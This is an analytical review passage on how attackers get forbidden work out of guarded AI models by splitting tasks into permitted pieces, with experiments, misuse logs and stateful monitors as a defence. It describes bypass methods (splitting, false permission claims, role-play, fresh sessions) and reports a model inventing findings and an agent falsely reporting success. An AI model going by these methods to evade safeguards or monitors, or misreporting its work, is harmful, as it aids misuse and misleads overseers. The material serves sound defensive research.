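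These experiments showed that permitted answers can shift a small model's beliefs substantially, but the experiments are weak evidence about danger. Subject experts had not considered the questions explicitly dangerous, and the attacker saw the correct answer among a handful of options, which is a large hint that real attackers don't get. The experiments also didn't compare the guarded model with a textbook or a search engine, so some of the leaked information may have been available there anyway. PAIR is a fairly simple jailbreak, and all the models are now old, so the comparison with jailbreaks would need repeating before anyone relied on it today.

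### What larger models add

The same permitted question may be more useful to an attacker when a better model answers it. The bound by Liao and colleagues accounts for this by relating the risk from $k$ combined answers to $\Delta$, the model's average error per answer relative to an ideal model of the training data.

Answers from separate conversations are independent, so their errors add up to $k\Delta$. Combining the answers cannot increase this total, because the combiner uses only the answers. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome therefore differs by at most $\sqrt{k\Delta/2}$.

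With five questions and $\Delta = 0.001$ nats, the gap is at most 0.05. If the ideal model's answers would yield a forbidden result 30% of the time, the real model's would yield one between 25% and 35% of the time. But $\Delta$ is measured over a whole answer, and no real model is likely to come that close to its training data.

The theorem shows that a model with less error has a risk closer to the ideal model's. The ideal model's risk could be higher or lower than the current model's, so the theorem doesn't prove that larger models are more dangerous. If the training data lack the necessary pieces, the ideal model's risk may be close to zero. Safety training deliberately moves a model away from the ideal when it makes the model refuse a question a textbook would answer. The model's $\Delta$ may then be large, in which case the bound gives almost no information about its risk. The theorem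 also assumes the questions are fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses each question after reading the last answer.

Liao and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on model size. In the first, they had a language model break each of 100 sets of harmless instructions from WikiHow into separate facts. They then trained small models of five widths from scratch on text that included these facts but not the original instructions. The wider models gave the original instructions a higher probability.

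Wider models usually predict all text better, so the result depends on the control, which the paper describes in two ways. According to the appendix, the control models trained on facts from other instructions and then took the same test. If so, their worse performance suggests that the relevant facts helped. In the main text, the control is a second set of instructions whose facts were also in the training data, and it isn't clear why either set should then be easier to predict. In both versions, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each word of the instructions given the correct preceding words, so no model had to write the instructions itself.

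The second experiment was closer to an actual attack. It used 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of 12 areas such as fraud, privacy and chemistry. A 14-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed split each goal into five questions and combined the answers. Only the model that answered the questions varied. Four language models then judged which of two combined answers would help more in practice, and an answer won if at least three of them preferred it.

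Larger models tended to win within both families tested, Qwen3 (0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (1, 12 and 27 billion). Separate scores for each result, on a scale from 0 to 1, gave broadly the same order, averaging 0.85, 0.94 and 0.96 for the three Qwen models. If this pattern holds more widely, a task's reduction cost can fall when a provider releases a better model, even if the new model permits exactly the same requests as the old one.

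The size of the effect is much less certain. Depending on the judge, 69% to 90% of scores were the maximum, which makes strong models hard to tell apart. Agreement among the four judges was also modest. When they compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, at least three agreed on a winner for 81% of the goals, but all four agreed for only 21%.

More importantly, the experiment didn't test the 14-billion-parameter combiner alone. The smallest Qwen model is less than a twentieth of the combiner's size and still earned an average of 0.85. The combiner was told to use only the answers it received, but such a small model seems unlikely to have supplied most of what the judges rewarded. The comparisons between models are therefore more useful than the scores, which can't be read as uplift.

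Refusals explain some of the differences between families. DeepSeek's model refused 11% of the questions outright, more than any other, and did poorly compared with the larger Qwen and Gemma models. GPT-5.2's refusals were mostly partial, and its combined results had the highest average score, 0.98. In a partial refusal, a model might decline to choose a motor for someone's robot but explain that the choice depends on weight, wheel size and voltage, which tells the user what to ask about next.

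## How well splitting works in tests and in recorded misuse

Since 2024, researchers have tested splitting on short programs, biology questions and agents that operate a company's software. Security investigators have recovered logs of real attackers, who sometimes split tasks but more often lied about having permission.

### Hard harmless parts and easy harmful parts

In one of the 2024 experiments by Jones and colleagues, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. A strong model wrote the program, which was hard but harmless. Adding the flaw was the harmful step, and it was easy enough that a weak model did it. The strong model therefore never received a harmful request.

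The researchers paired each of three Claude 3 models with each of five downloadable models on 300 of these tasks. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the three, completed none alone because it refused. Llama 2 70B completed 2% alone, and the two models together completed 43%.

The researchers also had each model do both steps alone, to test whether splitting by itself explained the gain. Llama 2 70B reached only 3% this way, and Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B did worse than when they did the whole task at once. The gain therefore came from pairing a model that could write the program with one that would add the flaw.

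The 43% comes from pairing Llama 2 70B with Opus, which produced the largest uplift, 41 percentage points. Mistral 7B with Opus scored 50%, but Mistral 7B scored 24% alone, so Opus added about 25 points. For Mixtral 8x7B, Opus added only six. The quality of the strong model also mattered less than one might expect. Llama 2 70B scored 39% with Haiku, the weakest of the Claude models, and 43% with Opus, and the margins of error overlap. These figures give only modest support to Jones and colleagues' expectation that this kind of misuse would grow as models improve.

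Each attempt needed one request to the strong model. At a 43% success rate, each success took between two and three requests on average, which is about as few as a reduction can need.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Claude wrote the tasks, and GPT-4 judged the programs, though security experts would have judged them more reliably. The study didn't compare splitting with established jailbreaks. Jones and colleagues also tested automated splitting, in which the weak model proposed the harmless requests itself, and again found that pairs of models did better than single ones. But Brown and colleagues point out that newer models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, don't refuse the example tasks from that test.

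### Fifty questions that guarded models refuse

Brown and colleagues wanted questions that guarded models refuse and local models get wrong, and such questions turned out to be rare. They had GPT-4.1 turn questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the set that Glukhov and colleagues used, into harder and more dangerous ones. This produced 4,800 candidates. Three strong models agreed on the answer to 4,042 of them, and safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 of those. The researchers then kept only the questions that weak models got wrong in at least four runs out of five, which left 50 in biology. (The paper's appendix describes rounds of generation that add up to 7,500 candidates, so the share that survived was somewhere between 0.7% and 1%.)

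The last step removed about 19 of every 20 questions that Claude had refused. It would have removed only a little over a third if the weak models had been guessing among four options. So for most of the refused questions, a weak downloadable model often picked the right answer, and getting around the refusal would have added little.

The answer key depends on agreement among three models, which could all make the same mistake. Still, across ten models, scores on the 50 questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with scores on difficult biology tests, compared with 0.11 for the original Proxy questions.

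In the main experiment, the small model Qwen2.5-7B was both splitter and combiner, and each attack could use up to 12 requests to the guarded model per question. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. "Best jailbreak" is the highest score among four methods, and "improved splitting" uses a better splitter and more pieces.

| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Splitting | Improved splitting |
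|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

With ordinary splitting, GPT-5's help added about 15 points to what Qwen2.5-7B scored when it split the questions and answered the pieces itself, which was between 28% and 33%. With the improved kind of splitting, it added about 20. Splitting raised the score on GPT-5 from about 1% to about 50%, but this rise overstates the benefit because the test counts a refusal as a wrong answer. An attacker who gets a refusal can still guess, which yields 25% with four options.

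Lucky guesses also make the attacker look more knowledgeable than they are. If an attacker knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, then

$$\text{score} = k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

On this rough calculation, GPT-5 raised the share of questions that the attacker could really answer from about 7% (a score of 30%) to about 34% (a score of 50.6%). That is a substantial gain, but far from the near-total failure of safeguards that a jump from 1% to 50% might suggest. If one treats the 50 questions as a sample of all such questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

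Splitting beat the best jailbreak by a wide margin only against GPT-5 and o3. The results were close against the two Claude models and GPT-4o, and a jailbreak did better against Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks far better than the other models, so splitting may matter most where developers have already made jailbreaks difficult. But the comparison holds only for a limit of 12 requests. Some of these jailbreaks normally use more, so a patient attacker might get further with them.

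The attacker got about half the questions right even though GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the pieces. This is possible with multiple-choice questions because an attacker can often rule out the wrong options with incomplete information, whereas a program with half its parts missing usually doesn't run.

In a separate test with GPT-4.1 as the strong model, accuracy on the 50 questions rose with the number of pieces. To check whether this was because more pieces gave the models more opportunity to reason, Brown and colleagues also split the original Proxy questions, which strong models answer willingly. Splitting those questions lowered accuracy compared with asking them directly, so the gain on the refused questions came from information that a refusal would have withheld.

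The control also shows that splitting gives an attacker a worse answer than asking the whole question would. GPT-4.1 had helped to set the answer key, so it was evidently willing to answer these questions, although the test was presumably designed on the assumption that it would refuse.

Much of the uplift disappeared with stronger local models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without GPT-5, although help from Gemini 2.5 added 12 points. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points from GPT-5, but its unaided score was low partly because it refused many questions. Attackers can remove refusals from a model they run themselves. A Qwen3 model also helped set the answer key, which may have favoured Qwen3-235B.

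Brown and colleagues chose questions that were hard for the weak models of the time, and downloadable models have improved since. The 50 questions probably no longer measure uplift very well for an attacker who can run a large downloadable model.

The researchers also wrote 15 cybersecurity questions. Splitting helped less on these, partly because the guarded models refused fewer of them when asked directly. Some of the sample pieces in the paper openly ask for help with an attack. The splitter was a small model, and a better one might have found more requests that the guarded models would allow.

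### Agents inside a company's software

Most forbidden tasks involve more than answering a question. *Hidden in Plain Sight* tested agents that had to carry out the whole task in a simulated company with a database, shared files, a code repository and a chat system. Almost half of the 253 DecompBench tasks involve tampering with audit records or financial crime. GPT-4o split each task into pieces, and the agent received them one at a time. The researchers cleared the conversation after each piece, as if the next one came from a new account.

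In this design, each piece changes something in the company's systems, such as a file or a database entry, and the next piece continues from there, so no separate combiner is needed. The attacker needs an agent with access to those systems, which an employee might have but an outsider usually wouldn't.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent refused and the percentage it completed. A split task counts as refused if the agent declined any of its pieces. It counts as completed only if it passed every check, most of which automatically inspected the state of the systems.

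| Agent | Refused whole | Refused when split | Completed whole | Completed when split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

Six of the seven agents refused nearly every whole task but few of the split ones. GPT-5 refused 9.1% of split tasks, which, at an average of six pieces per task, corresponds to refusing about 2% of individual pieces if its refusals were independent. In the biology test, it left about half of the pieces unanswered. Office chores such as updating a record are much less suspicious than questions about pathogens, so the difficulty of getting each piece answered can differ greatly between domains.

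Over all tasks combined, the attacker made about nine requests per completed task with GPT-5 mini and 14 with Claude Opus 5. Running all the split tasks on one model took about 36 hours, or less than nine minutes per task. A real attack would take more effort, because the attacker in this test faced no account bans and needed no skill to split the tasks, since GPT-4o did the splitting.

Most of the remaining failures were execution errors. Refusals made up 3% to 32% of failed split tasks, depending on the agent. Claude Opus 5 refused 15% of the split tasks and made mistakes on another 43%, about as many as it completed. For four of the seven agents, the most common problem was using the company's software incorrectly, such as by entering a malformed command.

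Some of these errors would be hard for an attacker to notice. In one task, the agent misread a colleague's reply, passed the wrong value to the later steps and reported success throughout. In 57% of GPT-5 mini's execution failures, the first error came in the last third of the pieces.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers read through the agents' steps and attributed this to overthinking. If they are right, this protection is accidental and may disappear as agents become more reliable. The scoring can't confirm their explanation, because it would also record an error if an agent quietly avoided a suspicious step without refusing.

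Part of the gain from splitting does not come from avoiding refusals. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused 24% of the whole tasks and completed 16%, which is about 21% of those it attempted. If splitting had only removed its refusals, it should have completed about 20% of the split tasks, assuming that the refused tasks were no harder than the others. It completed 32%, so most of the improvement seems to have come from GPT-4o's planning, which turned a long job into short, explicit steps. In the biology test, splitting made harmless questions harder to answer, probably because splitting a difficult question removes context.

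The researchers also gave the whole tasks to Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed, and it completed none. This shows only that a very weak local model can't do the tasks without a plan. GLM-5.3, which can also be downloaded, completed more split tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. An attacker with the hardware to run GLM-5.3 without its refusals might not need a guarded model for these tasks. DecompBench is therefore good evidence that splitting gets around refusals, but much weaker evidence of uplift.

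Success showed no consistent trend with the number of pieces, unlike in the biology test. The two results are compatible because Brown and colleagues split the same biology questions into more pieces, whereas here the number of pieces varied between different tasks. Only one task had three pieces, and only one had nine.

The researchers also ran three of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, an earlier set of 365 harmful tasks. Splitting raised the completion rate from 30–33% to 45–51%. The gain was smaller on this set because the agents already completed many of the tasks without splitting. How dangerous splitting appears therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

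### What attackers' logs show

In experiments, the attacker splits tasks because researchers want to test splitting, whereas real attackers can use whatever works. In August 2026, Talos, the security research group at the networking company Cisco, published an analysis of AI coding tool logs that attackers had accidentally left exposed online. The logs come from the attackers' own machines, so they can show work that an AI company would see only as separate sessions.

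Talos found no sophisticated tricks. It calls false claims of ownership "one of the most common" ways past the safeguards, and models often accepted these claims without proof. Other attackers said they were taking part in a hacking contest or a bug bounty. Talos also saw attackers successfully split risky work across sessions and files. Mascellino (2026), *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, a news report on the findings, features splitting in its headline, but Talos lists it as one of several methods.

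Talos gives no totals for each method, but its post describes ten cases in some detail. By a rough count, attackers in six of them claimed ownership or permission, or said they were taking part in a contest or bounty. One case depended mainly on splitting. In another, the model pushed back and the attacker switched to a model without safeguards. In the other two, it is unclear how the attackers dealt with refusals, if they met any. Talos chose the cases to show a range of activity, so the six-to-one ratio is only a rough guide to how common each method is. The logs also come from people careless enough to expose them, and more careful attackers may split tasks more often.

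The false claims could be very simple. In one case, a model objected that a bulk email campaign was close to phishing, but withdrew the objection when the operator said the recipients were the site's own users. Another operator's AI tool refused to attack a live website without written authorisation, but in other conversations it accepted a bare statement that the target was the operator's own server.

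The case that depended on splitting was Hephaestus, a software toolkit for breaking into networks. It divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos found almost no sign of refusals, and the operators broke into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Dividing the work also let the toolkit run without supervision, so its makers may have wanted to do it anyway, in which case getting around the safeguards took little extra effort.

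Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) mentions another method, starting a new session partway through a task. This is about the crudest form of splitting, and it takes almost no effort. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection but that models also have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. Their requests are matched benign requests, and a model that demanded proof every time would slow their work.

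Some people who misuse a model split the task into separate requests from the start. Brown and colleagues cite people who used a model to apply for jobs under false identities, asking for cover letters and answers to interview questions. They also cite a man who set off a bomb in a vehicle in Las Vegas in January 2025, after asking ChatGPT separate questions about subjects such as ammunition and fireworks law. Nothing in their account suggests that these users had met a refusal and were trying to get around it, and people ordinarily ask a chatbot about one thing at a time.

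### The espionage campaign

The best-known case of splitting also involved a lie. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group's software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

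Yet Anthropic writes that "the key was role-play" in getting Claude to take part. The operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and said that Claude was helping to test defences. In a shorter summary, Anthropic mentions the splitting and the false claim together. The group used both, so we can't tell from this case whether either would have worked alone.

The campaign also gives some idea of the effort and risk involved. Each additional request took little effort. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, and an operator might spend only two to ten minutes on a stretch that took Claude one to four hours. But the group first had to build the software, and the operators had to check Claude's results because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work. The sustained activity eventually gave the group away, and Anthropic banned the accounts.

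Anthropic has since published more data on misuse, though none of it shows how common splitting is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. It counted the hacking techniques that users wanted help with, not how those users got past the safeguards. The espionage group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users, but differed from them in using software that linked the tasks together.

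Such software has become easier to get. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that the espionage group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, and that anyone could download tools that did much of the same work. Anthropic warns that its published cases are not typical of misuse. But software that already divides work among agents does much of the splitter's job, so splitting may become more common even among attackers who never think about safeguards.

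### Which route is cheapest

An attacker who wants a forbidden task done has at least four options: make a false claim, use a jailbreak, reduce the task to permitted ones, or run a local model that does the work without help. For much of the hacking in the Talos logs, the false claim probably took the least effort, because it needs only one sentence and neither a splitter nor a combiner. The model also receives the whole task, which avoids the loss of quality that splitting can cause.

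The fact that splitting is rare in these logs is therefore only weak evidence that it fails, and better evidence that attackers had an easier method. If an attacker can get help with a forbidden task by lying, a high reduction cost gives little protection, and a measure based on splitting alone would make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

The order may well be different in biology. A false claim does little against a filter that blocks a certain kind of answer for everyone, and GPT-5 resisted the tested jailbreaks much better than it resisted splitting. A reduction could therefore be the easiest route for someone without a strong local model. No comparable attackers' logs exist for biology, so this is a guess based on one test of 50 questions.

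Providers can also change which methods are easiest for attackers. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic now sends higher-risk security work through a programme that verifies defenders, which should make it less useful to simply claim permission. But a piece of a split task may look too ordinary to require verification, so more attackers may split tasks as lying becomes harder.

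## Recombining the answers: how capable the attacker must already be

An attacker who has collected every answer still has to combine them into a result. The hobbyist building the robot must notice what they haven't yet asked, test whether the recommended motor turns the wheel, remember which combinations have failed, and fit the parts onto one frame. The guarded model can't do this work because the hobbyist's questions don't reveal that there is a robot.

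In the earlier six-piece example, assembly worked 60% of the time and a success took 20 requests on average. If assembly worked only 10% of the time, a success would take an average of 120 requests.

Checking each answer saves a lot of repetition. Suppose a task has $n$ pieces, the model always replies, and each reply is correct with probability $q$. A combiner who can test each reply repeats only the wrong ones and needs $n/q$ requests on average. A combiner who learns only at the end that something is wrong, and has to start again, needs $n/q^n$. With $q = 0.9$, that is about 7 requests against 11 for six pieces, and 22 against 165 for twenty. Someone who can't test even the finished result may never know whether it works.

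### A test with four settings

Russinovich and colleagues, at Microsoft, designed their cybersecurity experiments to separate the strong model's contribution from everything else. They used four local models with their refusals removed, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as the strong models. The tasks came from CyBench, a set of 43 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench, which supplied 43 known flaws in real software. An attack on a BountyBench flaw counts only if it works on the flawed version of the software and fails on the repaired one.

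The researchers ran the tasks in four settings, with up to three attempts at each task. First, the strong model received the whole task with only its ordinary safeguards, which showed whether it could do it. Second, it received the same task with an added policy telling it to refuse such work. Third, the local model worked alone, with supporting software that kept notes on its plan and earlier commands and interrupted it when it repeated itself. Fourth, the local model kept the same software and could send questions to the strong model, which saw each question in a fresh session with the added policy still in force.

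A task entered the final comparison only if the strong model could solve it but refused it under the added policy, and the local model failed it alone. These gap tasks show a difference in capability between the two models. The table gives the number that each local model solved with help.

| Local model | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
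| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

The denominators differ because each pair of models has its own gap. GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the CyBench puzzles and Opus 4.8 solved 25. Working alone, the larger Gemma model failed to solve 14 of GPT-5.5's 32, and the smaller one failed to solve 21. The percentages in different rows are therefore out of different sets of puzzles.

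The task-by-task results allow a fairer comparison. All 14 puzzles in the larger Gemma's gap were also in the smaller one's. With GPT-5.5's help, the larger model solved eight of them and the smaller model solved none. With Opus 4.8, the larger model solved seven of nine and the smaller one solved none. The few CyBench puzzles that the smaller model did solve were all ones the larger model could solve without help.

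Which strong model gave the help seems to have mattered less. Muse-Glimmer solved the same six puzzles with either one.

Some of these successes may be due to luck. A local model that solves a puzzle on one attempt in five will fail three times in a row about half the time, and the puzzle then counts as part of the gap. Three more unaided attempts would solve it about half the time. The assisted setting gave the local models three new attempts, but the researchers report no second unaided round for comparison. Muse-Glimmer's failure on all its BountyBench gap tasks suggests that lucky recoveries were rare on that benchmark, at least for that model.

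On one BountyBench task, two attackers of almost the same size faced the same safeguard, and only the better combiner found a working reduction. Gemma-4-31B read the relevant files itself and sent three questions, each about whatever was currently blocking it. It tested the replies as it went and succeeded with both strong models. Muse-Glimmer sent Opus 4.8 a total of 66 questions over three attempts and failed every time. It kept sending questions about files that only it could open and facts it had already been given. Opus refused 19 of the questions.

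### What the biology scores can and can't show

In biology, the researchers scored written answers instead of counting solved tasks. The test covered eight steps of a hypothetical attack, with 25 answers per step in each setting. The supporting software accounts for 62.5% of the total gain in Gemma-4-31B's average score. GPT-5.5's help accounts for the other 37.5%, raising the average from 75.3 to 83.1 points out of 100.

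Those shares are averages over eight very different steps. GPT-5.5 added nothing on one step and almost 14 points on another, and on two it added more than the software did. If one treats the eight steps as a sample of all the steps the researchers might have chosen, GPT-5.5's average contribution is probably between 4 and 12 points. Individual answers varied even more, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points without GPT-5.5 and 9.1 with it, so a randomly chosen unaided answer would score higher than an aided one roughly three times in ten.

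Grok-4.3 graded all the answers, including those from a separate run in which it was the helper. That run also averaged 83.1, so there is no obvious sign that Grok-4.3 gave higher scores to answers it had helped produce.

A bigger problem is that a rubric gives points for what a plan contains, so a plan with nine good steps and one fatal mistake can score well and still fail. There is also no reason to think that a rise from 75 to 83 points makes success 8 percentage points more likely.

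Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested people in a laboratory instead. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use leading models from mid-2025 with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

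Yet a larger share of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than the others but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. They could get answers easily but had trouble telling which were wrong.

So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a doubling of the completion rate. The models it used are also well over a year old. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes newer work in which current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. The trial is therefore good evidence that high scores on written tests can coexist with failure in the laboratory, but it is a poor guide to what today's models could help a novice do.

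Models help much more with work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But the models often did better alone than the novices using them, so in those cases some of the models' ability was lost when a novice combined the answers.

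An attacker could avoid that loss by leaving more of the assembly to software. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that agents can increasingly run some biological design workflows by themselves. Where they can, the attacker needs less skill.

### Does a good splitter need any help?

A natural objection is that anyone who understands a forbidden task well enough to split it could probably do it without the guarded model. If so, most people who could carry out a reduction don't need one. Jones and colleagues recognised an early form of this problem in 2024. They restricted their argument to attackers with limited abilities, because an attacker who can already produce the harmful output gains nothing from combining models.

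They gave two situations in which an attacker would be limited this way. One is automation, where a person fixes a strategy in advance and software has to carry it out, perhaps thousands of times. An expert who could write one malicious program by hand may still want help producing many. The other is a task that no human can do unaided. The objection is therefore weaker when the attacker lacks labour rather than knowledge.

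There is also direct evidence that splitting is a separate skill from knowing the answers. Brown and colleagues improved their small splitter by training it only on harmless questions. When no strong model took part, the trained splitter led to scores of 30% to 32% on their biology questions, about the same as the untrained one. It had learned almost nothing that helped it answer the questions. With a strong model answering the pieces, the improved attack scored about 17 points higher than the ordinary one against o3 and 5 points higher against GPT-5. (That attack also used more pieces, so the training doesn't explain the whole improvement.)

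The older programming experiment by Jones and colleagues had a similar result. Alone, Llama 2 13B completed none of the tasks and Llama 2 70B completed 2%. With Claude 3 Opus's help, the smaller model completed only 4%, while the larger completed 43%. On BountyBench, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B also had equal scores unaided, each solving 14 of 43 tasks. With GPT-5.5's help, Gemma solved three more and Qwen solved no more, but this difference is small enough to be chance.

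The best evidence for the objection is that the smaller Gemma model failed all 14 puzzles, even though it had the same software and the same access to GPT-5.5 as the larger one. It struggled with more than splitting the task, since a local model also has to recognise a useful reply and build on it. The novices in the laboratory trial had a similar problem, although they were free to ask for the whole procedure.

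The objection seems right about attackers at both extremes. A very weak attacker can't use the help, and a very strong one doesn't need it. For the attackers in between, uplift depends on two quantities. Let $w$ be the share of the strong model's tasks that the local model can do alone, and $u$ the share of the remaining tasks that it can do with help. Then

$$\text{uplift} = (1-w)\,u.$$

On GPT-5.5's 32 puzzles, the smaller Gemma has a $w$ of 0.34 and a $u$ of 0.10, which gives an uplift of 6 percentage points. The larger, more capable Gemma has a $w$ of 0.56 and a $u$ of 0.57, so its uplift is 25 points, about four times as much, even though it had less room to improve.

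As $w$ approaches 1, uplift must eventually fall. Something like this happened on the biology questions of Brown and colleagues, where GPT-5 helped the smallest Qwen model most and the largest not at all. These questions were multiple-choice and needed much less assembly than a hacking puzzle, which may be why even the smallest model benefited. The skill level at which an attacker gains most therefore probably varies a good deal between kinds of task.

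### What better open models change

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keep improving, and attackers can use them as local models. This lowers reduction costs even if the provider's safeguards stay exactly the same. In the six-piece example, suppose a new local model can do three of the pieces itself and assembles the result correctly 90% of the time instead of 60%. At two requests for each remaining piece, the average cost falls from 20 requests to

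$$\frac{3 \times 2}{0.9} \approx 6.7.$$

A better local model may also be able to split the task in ways that were too difficult for the old one. Having more options can lower the reduction cost but never raise it.

The same progress leaves the provider with less to protect. Of GPT-5.5's 32 puzzles, an attacker using the smaller Gemma cannot solve 21 without help, and one using the larger Gemma cannot solve 14. With GPT-5.5's help, those numbers fall to 19 and 6. If a later local model solved all 32 alone, the attacker would need no requests to GPT-5.5. The reduction cost would then be only the cost of running that model, and GPT-5.5's refusals would still inconvenience honest users without keeping these puzzles from the attacker.

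A very low reduction cost can therefore mean either that the attacker can easily get valuable help from the guarded model or that the attacker hardly needs that help. Uplift distinguishes the two cases, so it should be reported alongside the cost and measured with the same local model.

Some developers already assess risk relative to what else is available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a dangerous biological task with either Beam, the model awaiting release, or Kimi K3. They averaged 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. The difference was not statistically significant and the trial covered only one pathogen, but the developer used the result as one input in judging how much risk the release would add.

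Uplift won't necessarily disappear as open models improve, because guarded models are improving too and may help with harder tasks. Brown and colleagues also point out that a guarded model can be useful to an attacker who has an equally capable local one. The two models may be good at different things, or the provider may connect its model to tools and data that the attacker lacks. The provider may also run its model a hundred times faster than the attacker can. A test that counts only completed tasks would miss the benefit of finishing the same work in a day instead of three months.

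Russinovich and colleagues suggest making the combiner harder to obtain by building open models whose refusals are harder to remove. They would judge these protections partly by whether a modified model can still plan a long task and use outside help. Such protections wouldn't stop a person who splits the task and combines the answers by hand. They also depend on the developers of open models rather than the provider whose model is being misused, and they wouldn't affect models people have already downloaded.

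## Monitoring a user's requests together

A provider can make splitting harder with a stateful monitor, which keeps a record of what users ask and judges their requests together.

### How a stateful monitor works

Suppose the hobbyist from the robot example asks about batteries on Monday, motors on Tuesday and light sensors on Wednesday. The monitor files all three requests under the hobbyist's account and gives each one a suspicion score. It may keep the most suspicious requests, a running summary or the whole history. It evaluates each new request together with this record, because requests about a battery, a motor and a sensor are much stronger evidence of a robot than a request about any one of them. The monitor then releases the answer, blocks it or restricts the account.

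The monitor has to act before the user gets the last piece they need. If a hobbyist already has the answers about batteries and motors, withholding the one about sensors is enough to keep the plan incomplete, unless they can get it elsewhere. An alarm raised after the sensor answer was given could still lead to a ban, but by then the hobbyist would have the whole plan.

### Detecting split biology questions

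Brown and colleagues tested this kind of monitor on the biology questions they wrote to measure uplift. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of harmful cases a monitor catches against the share of benign cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold for raising an alarm changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

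Llama Guard 3, a standard filter that scored each request alone, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the pieces of split questions. Training it on a fifth of the prompts raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76. This gave the defender an advantage, since a real provider wouldn't normally have samples from the attacker's own splitter. But the benign examples made the test harder, because they were also pieces of biology questions, taken from ones that models usually answer.

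The stateful monitor stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and gave them to a model that judged the user. With the trained filter as the judge, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With a larger model, Llama 3 70B, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse than the trained filter at judging single requests but better at judging them together.

The buffer also did better than a simpler monitor that read only a user's latest requests. In that monitor, harmless requests soon replaced the older harmful ones. Even with the buffer, false alarms rose significantly when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history.

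Each "user" in this test was a random sample of 10 to 400 prompts. The result therefore shows how well a monitor can recognise someone who keeps asking for pieces of dangerous questions. It is much weaker evidence of whether the monitor would notice a single six-piece task before the sixth answer.

### Why most flagged users may be honest

The number of honest people a monitor flags depends on how rare attackers are, which the AUC doesn't take into account. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested one monitor with an AUC of 0.96, which caught 95.6% of harmful split tasks at a threshold that flagged no more than 10% of benign ones.

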